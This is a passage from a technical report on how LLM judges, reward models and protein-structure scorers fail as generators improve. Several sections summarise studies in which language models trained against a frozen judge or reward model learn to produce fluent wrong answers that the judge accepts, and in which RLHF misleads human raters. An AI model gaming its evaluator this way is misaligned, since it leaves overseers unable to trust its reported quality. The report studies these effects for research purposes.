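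The paper suggests that strong reasoning models gain little from judging their own work because they have already checked it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1 to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The errors left in a self-checked answer are those the first check missed, and a second check by the same model is likely to miss many of them again.

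A judge's size and general ability did not reliably make up for the strength of the generator. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the rise in false acceptance persisted with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with two Qwen3 judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, although it appeared less steep with those two. On text reasoning problems, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more than GPT-4o.

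The generators in these studies were open models with up to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, all well behind the strongest systems of 2026. The experiments therefore do not show how today's best judges handle errors from today's best generators.

### Judges trained on older answers

The judges above were general language models following a prompt. A judge trained on graded answers could depend more on the generators that wrote those answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker generators and then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. This is close to the definition of a frozen scorer, except that the judges compared two answers instead of grading one.

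Each pair had a right and a wrong answer to the same question from the same generator. In the main tests, on olympiad-style mathematics, the weak generators solved 17 to 26% of the problems and the strong ones 42 to 50%. The team trained three language models as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges were less accurate on the strong generators' answers than on the weak generators'. The judges only had to pick the better answer in each pair, so their lower accuracy reflects worse ranking, not the choice of a pass mark.

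Singh and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training nine judges on the strong generators' answers. Eight of them did worse on the weak generators' answers than on the strong ones. This counts against harder-to-spot errors from strong generators as the main cause, because such errors should have made the judges do worse on the strong answers.

The main problem is more likely that judges do worse on answers unlike those in their training data, whether those answers are stronger or weaker. Performance generally fell more when judges moved from weak answers to strong ones, so greater difficulty may still explain part of the drop.

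Training judges on the strong generators' answers recovered some of the lost accuracy. On those answers, they always beat judges trained on weak generators' answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Both groups took the same test, so the difference comes from the training data and not from harder questions. The gain was largest when judges learned from examples of both good and bad verdicts, and small when they only imitated good ones.

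A judge in use has to score answers to new questions as well as answers from new generators. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of new questions separately by keeping the generators the same. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, so a judge's accuracy can fall in use even if the generators don't change.

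## What happens when outputs are optimised against a scorer

The generators in the last two sections improved without training against the scorers that judged them. AlphaFold2, for instance, learned from experimental protein structures, not from DeepAccNet's ratings.

When someone selects outputs or trains a generator to raise one scorer's score, the generator can learn to produce errors the scorer misses without getting any better at its task.

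### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

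They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the starting one. For best-of-n selection the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it, and each method has its own values for both. True quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about n = 1,400 and the gain disappears at about n = 200 billion. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

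Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

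They also compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy. The larger one started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In this small test, the more capable generator did not exploit the scorer more.

Independent, normally distributed scoring errors, the simple case described earlier, could not have caused the fall in true quality.

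The same curve appears in training methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from such methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in KL divergence, but about as well as a quadratic in d, so its exact form matters less than the rise and fall in quality.

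Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data limits the possible gain. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even perfect knowledge of those answers only lets a developer pick the best of them, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number grows. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40%.

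A developer should therefore let the generator's distance from its starting point grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested the relation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

Like the reference scores in Landesberg's study, a gold reward model is only a stand-in for true quality. If the proxy and the gold model both give high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, the experiment counts that answer as good.

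### Approval rises while accuracy stays flat

Training can also exploit human scorers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training a language model on human approval made people accept more of its wrong answers.

Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied the same problem with AI judges. (This is not the Zhou who led *Variation in Verification*, the earlier comparison of generators.) In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from the GSM8K collection, then graded them without seeing the correct answers. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the cycle ran twice. Zhou measured accuracy on separate test problems, using an answer key that the judge never saw.

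For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Zhou also froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers to a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. This test held general ability nearly constant, unlike the comparison of weak and strong generators, so the rise came from what the generator had learned to write.

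Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B were worse at separating the 4B model's right answers from its wrong ones after training than before. Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the training, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, while the published figures imply that its acceptance of right answers fell from about 95% to 93%. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and its acceptance of right answers fell from 75% to 65%. An equal rise in every answer's score could explain much of the false acceptance in *Variation in Verification*, but it does not fit these results because it would have increased acceptance of right answers too.

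The wrong answers that passed the judge after training had a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding does not explain the extra approvals. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the training method alone did not cause the problem.

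The size of the effect depended heavily on the experimental conditions. In the main experiment, the generator had to answer in a restricted format without step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model could solve 93% of the problems as a judge with reasoning allowed. When the generator could reason too, its accuracy started at 76 to 88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

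The gap between the judge's pass rate and the generator's accuracy can never exceed the generator's error rate, because a judge cannot pass more than 100% of answers. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the judge is good. In one test with reasoning switched on, the generator started at 84% accuracy and the gap was 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

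Chance also affected the results. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, approval rose without a rise in accuracy in three of five runs, but not in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B than with Qwen3. Llama accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, so training had fewer mistaken approvals to reinforce.

Selection alone can produce the same gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. Choosing the program it rated highest for each problem widened the gap between the share it approved and the share that passed hidden tests from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Some other judges rejected too many programs instead. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to be strict, the share of its top choices that it approved was 11 points below the share that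 passed the tests, but with a lenient prompt it was 72 points above.

False acceptance almost disappeared when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. On the 128-problem subset, the original 4B judge then accepted 1.2% of the trained generator's wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution and reject when unsure. The judge could already solve nearly all of these problems, but the candidate's answer had influenced its verdicts. In this report's terms, the change turned a single-output scorer into a reference-generating one.

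Committing to an answer first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. On the coding task, doing so narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7B judge.

### Judge quality and the gap between generator and judge

These results leave open whether a better generator exploits the same judge faster. One view is that exploitation depends mainly on how far the judge's ability exceeds the generator's. If so, a frozen judge would become easier to exploit as generators improve. Another view is that it depends mainly on the judge's quality, regardless of the generator.

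Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these views by training two generators, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against frozen judges of various sizes and families. During reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, each answer's reward was based on the probability the judge gave to "Yes, it is correct". Wang ran each of the 12 pairings two to four times and used accuracy on 200 separate problems as the independent check.

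The table shows the seven pairings with the 0.5B generator, which solved 33% of the separate problems before training. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one. Each pass mark stayed at the level that accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy at step 150 |
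|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Every judge came to accept far more wrong answers, and accuracy fell furthest under the weakest judges. No pairing in the study raised average accuracy on the separate problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. The trained generators mostly wrote ordinary, fluent solutions with a calculation error or an incorrect set-up, rather than strange strings of text that trigger approval.

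The short training may partly explain why accuracy stayed flat. But the 1.5B generator improved by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's reward caused that model's flat accuracy. The 0.5B generator made no detectable gain with either reward.

To separate the two views, Wang compared a 3B judge that was 6.3 times the size of its 0.5B generator with a 7B judge that was 4.9 times the size of its 1.5B generator. Despite its larger size advantage, the 3B judge's false acceptance rate rose halfway from its starting level to 100% after about 26 steps, compared with 90 steps for the 7B judge. Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to end up less badly fooled (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker (−0.30), and its confidence interval included zero.

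The generator's size had no consistent effect. Against the 7B judge, the 1.5B generator reached the halfway point sooner than the 0.5B one, but the two reached an earlier threshold about equally fast. Against the 3B judge, the larger generator took longer to reach that earlier threshold.

This is mild evidence against the idea that better generators exploit a judge faster, but 12 pairings are too few to rule it out. The correlations with AUC and with the gap are not clearly different. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as their generators, and the one smaller judge could solve about as many problems as its generator. Wang cites 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which the judge was weaker than the generator, and weakening the judge further made exploitation faster. Improving the generator might therefore affect exploitation more once the generator is stronger than the judge.

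Size also predicted robustness poorly across judge families. With the 0.5B generator, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with false acceptance rates from 47% (Qwen) to 89% (OLMo). A developer would have to test each judge rather than infer its robustness from its size.

### Which of a judge's errors carry over to new questions

A generator does limited damage if it learns to repeat one rewarded wrong answer, and more if it learns a pattern that also affects questions outside its training set. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced both kinds of learning in 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

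The generators answered short factual questions from memory or said they did not know, which earned 0.5. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not. Each run trained the generator on 750 questions and then tested it on about 750 new ones. An answer counted as right if it matched the key or if Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted it after checking it against the reference answer. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet on 93% of the items they could settle.

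Generators' success at getting wrong answers accepted mostly did not carry over to new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the generator trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. An artificial grader that accepted wrong answers at random, but always made the same decision about the same answer, gave a similar result. After a generator was trained against it, this grader accepted 83 to 85% of the generator's wrong answers on the training questions and about 35% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

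When a judge rejected most correct answers to one kind of question, the effect did carry over to other questions of that kind. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia, that were not in the training set. Its training questions included 12 about other former states that it answered correctly, but a strict judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama declined to answer 98% of the 187. It could still name most of the capitals, since it gave the right one for 94% of the states it had refused when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

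Changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers confirmed the cause. Rejecting all 12 instead of none raised the refusal rate on unseen former capitals from 5% to 90%, in a set of verdicts that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. The generator refused fewer questions of other kinds, so the problem did not show up in overall accuracy or refusal rates.

These false rejections appeared because the judges had to be strict to teach the generator when not to answer. When trained with the Qwen judge at its default setting, Llama lost none of the capitals it knew, but it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. At a middle setting, Llama lost 38 to 42% of the capitals with two of four judges and 3 to 7% with the other two.

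A simple reward without a judge avoided most of this damage. Yue and Vance rewarded a generator for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 earlier samples had agreed on, or for declining if there was no such answer. Averaged across six combinations of generator and question set, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key. The generators declined on only 9 to 11% of the capitals they knew. The method did worse for Qwen on one question set, where the samples often agreed on wrong answers.

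Graders' preferences about form also carried over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the generator wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This could explain why judges in the GSM8K experiments accepted more errors even on new problems. A generator can present a solution to any problem confidently and tidily, while a memorised wrong number would not help with a new one. The answers in the factual experiments were only a few words long, so they had less room for such habits. A penalty also kept those generators close to their starting models, which may have limited what they learned.

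### Reward models that do well on tests and badly in training

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not predict what happens when a generator trains against it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a chatbot based on Qwen3-32B for emotional conversation. Part of the reward came from a model that judged whether a reply sounded human.

They built two versions of that judge. One saw only the reply, whereas the single-output scorers in this report also see the prompt. The other saw both the reply and the preceding conversation. On an ordinary test set, the version without context was 90.8% accurate and the version with context was 89.5% accurate. On a set of difficult machine-written replies, the version without context scored 90.6% and the version with context scored only 31.3%.

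The judge without context did better in tests, but the chatbot trained against it learned to produce natural-sounding language at the expense of logical consistency. Because this judge never saw the previous message, it could not detect replies that sounded human but made little sense as answers. Training against the judge with context gave a better balance between natural language and coherence, and the team considered that version the only usable choice. They describe the loss of consistency in words but give no independent measurement of it.

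The difficult test replies came from an earlier training run, in which the chatbot had learned to fool a general-purpose AI judge. The judge without context could recognise nearly all of these replies, but the chatbot still found a new weakness. A test set built from past failures covers only the kinds of error that appeared in earlier training.

A second comparison in the same project had a similar result. WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gave each reply a number, chose the more empathetic reply 98% of the time on the main test. The team's own 32-billion-parameter empathy judge, which compared two replies, scored 93.3%, though its test was harder because it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. During training, WorldPM rewarded longer and longer replies until they reached the maximum length, while training with the comparative judge progressed more steadily.

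Zhang and colleagues trace this to WorldPM's training data, in which the preferred replies were usually longer. Relying on length therefore did little harm to WorldPM's test results, but it became a serious fault when outputs were optimised against it. Having WorldPM compare each reply with a fixed good one delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, but did not prevent it.

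### Generators that never trained on the scorer

These experiments show that a frozen scorer can get much worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones even when the generator's ability does not improve, so they cannot show that greater ability has this effect. In Zhou's and Wang's studies, the generator's accuracy stayed flat or fell while false acceptance rose, so training against the scorer must have caused the increase.

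However, training did not cause all of the judges' errors. Zhou's 4B judge accepted 65% of wrong answers at the start, and Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56%. Training made the kinds of generator errors they missed more common. A new generator could also happen to make more such errors, for instance because it writes more fluently.

Errors learned from one scorer can also fool another. When Qwen3-4B was trained with itself as the judge, the wrong answers it learned to write also passed more often with judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which were not used in its training. Wang found less transfer. Errors learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, and those learned against stronger Qwen judges fooled it only partly.

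Transfer matters for real language models because, as Aouad and colleagues note, their later training typically involves an explicit or implicit model of human preferences. A developer may never have trained a new generator against an old judge, but the generator has probably trained against other scorers that share some of the judge's weaknesses. This earlier training may partly explain why judges in *Variation in Verification* accepted more errors from stronger generators. It is less likely to explain the protein results, because structure predictors are not usually trained to get high scores from outside scorers.

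A researcher could isolate the effect of ability by training a generator only on correct answers until it improved substantially, then having a frozen judge grade its remaining errors. Zhou's control, which rewarded correct answers, came close to this. The judge's gap hardly changed, but accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points, too little to represent a new generation of models. Wang's 1.5B generator improved by 5.4 points with the same kind of reward, but the study did not record how often the judges accepted its answers.

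## Remedies that compare outputs with one another

Comparing an output with other attempts at the same problem can give a scorer evidence that the output alone does not provide. Independent attempts that succeed tend to agree, while those that fail often fail in different ways.

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives. Two independent attempts are both right 16% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 3.6% of the time. A shared answer is therefore right 82% of the time, however polished either attempt looks. But if every wrong attempt gives the same answer, two attempts agree on that answer 36% of the time, and a shared answer is right only 31% of the time. That is lower than the 40% for a single attempt, so agreement is then evidence against the answer.

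The attempts also have to be sampled separately. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) contrasts voting over separately sampled solutions with checking one solution repeatedly as it develops. Separate solutions can outvote an error, but successive checks of one solution share most of their reasoning and therefore its errors, so their agreement shows only that the model has not changed its answer.

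### When the largest group of structures is wrong

Fadini and colleagues describe two CASP16 complexes that show how much consensus scoring depends on the pool of structures. For both, the entry MULTICOM_LLM rated each structure by its average similarity to the others. On T1269v1o, 58% of the structures had a TM-score above 0.7, and the method picked the best one available, with a TM-score of 0.978. On T1218o, bad structures formed the largest cluster, and the method chose from that cluster, with a selection loss of 0.635. ModFOLDdock2, which uses several measures of similarity, also ranked wrong shapes first on T1218o, and its scores correlated negatively with true quality.

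Consensus scoring can therefore reject a well-formed error that appears only once in the pool, but not one that the generator makes in most of its outputs, like the extended helix in T1226.

A single-output scorer sometimes does better, as EnQA did on H1204, the nanobody target mentioned at the start. MULTICOM_LLM used EnQA for three early targets, including H1204, before switching to average similarity. Fadini and colleagues report that EnQA ranked good structures first on these targets, although its scores correlated poorly with true quality. Three targets are too few to show which method is better.

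### StrMQA: comparing with its own predictions

StrMQA, the reference-generating scorer behind CASP16's MIEnsembles-Server entry, works as follows:

1. A prediction system called DMFold collects related protein sequences and arranges them into several alternative alignments.
2. A modified version of AlphaFold2 predicts 100 structures from each of the five best alignments. StrMQA takes five of the structures with the highest confidence, from different alignments, as its references.
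3. StrMQA measures how closely each candidate resembles each reference, using TM-score, lDDT and, for complexes, the interface measure DockQ.
4. It adds the candidate's similarity to known protein structures and ratings from two single-output scorers, DeepAccNet and VoroIF-GNN.
5. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, combines these numbers into an estimate of quality.

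StrMQA's developers credit its first place for overall fold at CASP16 largely to accurate references. On target H1213, the references had TM-scores of about 0.95 or higher, and StrMQA chose a structure with a TM-score of 0.976, which was 0.011 below the best.

All five references for T1249v1, the failure described earlier, had TM-scores below 0.40. StrMQA's estimates correlated negatively with true quality, even though the DeepAccNet ratings among its inputs correlated positively. The random forest had presumably learned to rely mainly on the references, which is sensible when they are good.

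StrMQA compares candidates with reference structures predicted by AlphaFold2, so its scores can differ from the majority when most candidates are wrong. However, errors in the references also affect the scores. If the candidates come from AlphaFold2 too, they may contain the same errors as the references, and those errors will then look correct in the comparison.

### GATE: giving small clusters an equal chance

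Liu and colleagues designed GATE to keep the information in the pool without letting the largest cluster dominate:

1. GATE builds a graph in which each structure is a node, and links two structures if the TM-score between them exceeds 0.5.
2. If the average similarity in the pool is below 0.8, it sorts the structures into clusters. It then draws many samples of up to 50 structures, taking equal numbers from each cluster. If the pool is more uniform, it samples at random.
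3. It describes each structure by its average similarity to the others and by ratings from single-output scorers, including EnQA, DProQA and VoroIF-GNN.
4. A graph transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node, uses these descriptions and the similarities between linked structures to predict each structure's TM-score.
5. GATE combines the predictions for each structure from all the samples that include it.

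An invented pool shows why equal sampling matters. Suppose 80 structures share a wrong fold and 20 share the right one, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.4 between the groups. Over the whole pool, a wrong structure has an average similarity of 0.80 and a right one 0.50. In a sample with 20 of each, both averages are 0.64. Similarity no longer favours the wrong fold, so the single-output ratings can determine which fold is chosen.

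On the CASP15 complexes, GATE's average selection loss was 0.119, compared with 0.141 for plain consensus, a difference that was not statistically significant. GATE's main benefit was avoiding some of the largest failures. Five of the 41 complexes account for more than the whole gain, and on one of them, T1161o, the loss fell from 0.469 to zero. On the other 36, GATE's loss was on average about 0.018 higher than that of plain consensus. Part of this increase came from T1181o, where Liu and colleagues blame the high loss on the program that compared GATE's choice with the real structure.

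This result depended on the single-output ratings. When Liu and colleagues removed them, GATE's loss rose to 0.151 and its correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.66, both worse than plain consensus. Most of the scorers had correlated poorly with true quality on their own, but they evidently added information that similarity did not provide.

At CASP16, GATE and MULTICOM_LLM had almost the same average loss, 0.122 and 0.123, but their results on individual targets differed much more. On H1215, a fluorescent protein bound to a nanobody, average similarity selected a common structure with the chains wrongly joined, for a loss of 0.377. GATE selected a good structure from a smaller cluster, for a loss of 0.003. MULTICOM_LLM used EnQA on the three early targets, so the averages do not strictly compare GATE with consensus alone. GATE's loss of 0.284 on H1204 raised its average by about 0.008, much more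 than the gap between the two entries.

Measuring all these similarities takes a lot of computing. A pool of 270 structures has 36,315 pairs, and the largest MassiveFold pool, with 8,040 structures, has more than 32 million. GATE skipped two large CASP16 complexes for lack of computing power. For the MassiveFold task, MULTICOM_LLM first used AlphaFold's confidence scores to cut each pool to 200 structures. This makes comparison feasible, but it can remove a good structure with a low confidence score before comparing it with the others.

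Like plain consensus, GATE correlated less well with true quality when one system produced all the candidates. Its correlation was 0.71 on the CASP16 pools but 0.41 on the MULTICOM4 pools described earlier, where a narrower range of quality may explain part of the difference.

### Majority voting over final answers

For language models, the simplest form of consensus is majority voting, also called self-consistency. A program samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. The reasoning and prose don't affect the count, so a wrong answer gets no extra votes for being well presented.

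Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested majority voting on 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. A perfect method of choosing among the 16 responses could therefore have raised accuracy by only 9.3 percentage points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the responses was correct, so comparing them could not have produced the right answer.

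Ma and Zhang then looked for evidence good enough to overturn a vote. They generated eight more responses and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the vote, but running programs written by the model worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. A more accurate second model corrected up to 9.04 per 100, but no combination of two models was clearly better than the more accurate model alone.

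Voting can also make a model less accurate on a particular question. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote over 64 responses is then right only about 8% of the time, because more votes make the most common answer more likely to win.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 responses was less accurate than taking one response on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly improved accuracy on a minority of questions.

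Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, so strong agreement did not identify the safe cases. Both are small, older models, and these questions were very hard for them, so stronger models should have lower rates of harm on the same test. The same effect could still occur on questions where a stronger model's most likely answer is wrong.

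### Mistakes that different models share

Polling different models may not yield much more independent answers, because models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a developer would need an answer key to identify it.

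*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this on a much larger scale, comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

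More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same developer. Their statistical model of the HELM results predicts about 74% agreement on wrong answers between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The corresponding figure on the other leaderboard is about 45%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and models.

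Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and two accurate models will be counted as sharing an error if both give the right answer but the answer key is wrong. But a tempting wrong option can mislead a vote whatever makes it tempting. This agreement and the similar result from Goel and colleagues suggest that better generators make fewer errors, but that comparing their outputs will miss a larger share of them.

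Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, so the model acting as judge was a reference-generating scorer. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A frozen judge of this kind could therefore become too strict as generators overtake it, rather than accept more plausible-looking errors.

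### Judging two answers side by side

A judge that compares two answers side by side can choose the right one even when the wrong one is more common. Seeing both also makes differences easier to notice, as when GPT-5 told apart answers it had graded identically. But the judge may notice differences in style as readily as differences in substance.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that comparing answers made judges more sensitive to style. They used four open models as judges and recorded which of two answers each preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewriting changed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they saw the answers side by side, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

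In a second test, the judges assessed only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them, so a tie was the correct result. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied for 85 to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie for only 2 to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Some of the stability of separate scoring may come from missing small differences of every kind, including those that matter.

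A judge forced to choose between two outputs can also pick a winner when it would score them almost equally. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant overall. The same judge still picked winners when it compared the answers, but on many questions with nearly equal scores, its choice changed when it repeated the comparison.

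The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. Tripathi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results. They left GPT models out of one analysis partly because those models' choices depended so strongly on order. Checking both orders doubles the number of judgements, so comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 240, while grading each answer separately takes 16. The results may not produce a ranking, since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More comparisons do not guarantee better selection, as Landesberg found when judges compared all the pairs among four candidates.

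### RightDiff: training a judge to ignore differences in style

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the benefits of comparison while making judges less sensitive to style. Their judge, RightDiff, first lists the differences between two answers, with quotations, and labels each one material or immaterial. Factual errors are material, while length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. It then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and chooses a winner.

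A larger model produced the training examples by carrying out the same stages separately. It wrote the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without access to the answers. This made it harder for the model to choose an answer first and then invent reasons for it.

RightDiff learned from 50,000 such examples, then from reinforcement learning on 5,000 harder comparisons. The reward in the second step was

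R = R(verdict) × R(reasons)

R(verdict) is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise. R(reasons) measures what share of a list of verified differences and criteria the judge found. A judge that picks the right answer but finds two of four listed points earns 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. Only a limited number of the judge's claims count, and each can match only one point on the list, so the judge can't earn extra reward by making many claims or vague ones.

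The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of choosing the better answer, and RM-Bench, which also varies style. The last column shows the rate of correct verdicts that lacked the verified reasons.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without the verified reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% | not reported |
| ArmoRM, a single-output reward model | 90.4% | 67.7% | not reported |
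| Qwen3-8B after learning from examples | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| The same model, then rewarded only for correct verdicts | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| RightDiff, 8 billion parameters | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts improved its performance on RewardBench but worsened it on RM-Bench. It also nearly doubled how often the judge reached a correct verdict without giving the verified reasons. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judge relying more on surface cues. Adding a reward for matching the verified reasons reversed both problems. This is good evidence that the training objective affects how much a comparative judge relies on form, although another language model decided whether the reasons matched.

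The comparison with other judges is less decisive. ArmoRM, which rates one answer at a time, scored higher than RightDiff on RewardBench, and the general-purpose models in the full comparison all date from 2024. RightDiff's advantage was also small when Chen and colleagues used it to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting model had a length-corrected win rate of 42.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.5% when they used Skywork-RM, a single-output reward model, instead.

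Chen and colleagues did not compare RightDiff's accuracy on weak and strong generators, so although it resisted the effects of style on RM-Bench, it may still miss the subtler errors of newer models. It also takes more compute to run than a reward model that returns one number, because it writes out its analysis before each verdict. In the benchmark tests, this analysis could run to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and the team ran every comparison twice, once in each order.

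## Remedies that add reference answers, critics, more scorers or new training data

Comparing candidate outputs cannot reveal an error that they all share. Catching it requires information from outside those outputs, such as a verified answer, another model's criticism or the result of running a program. Developers can also combine several scorers or retrain a scorer on newer errors.

### Reference answers

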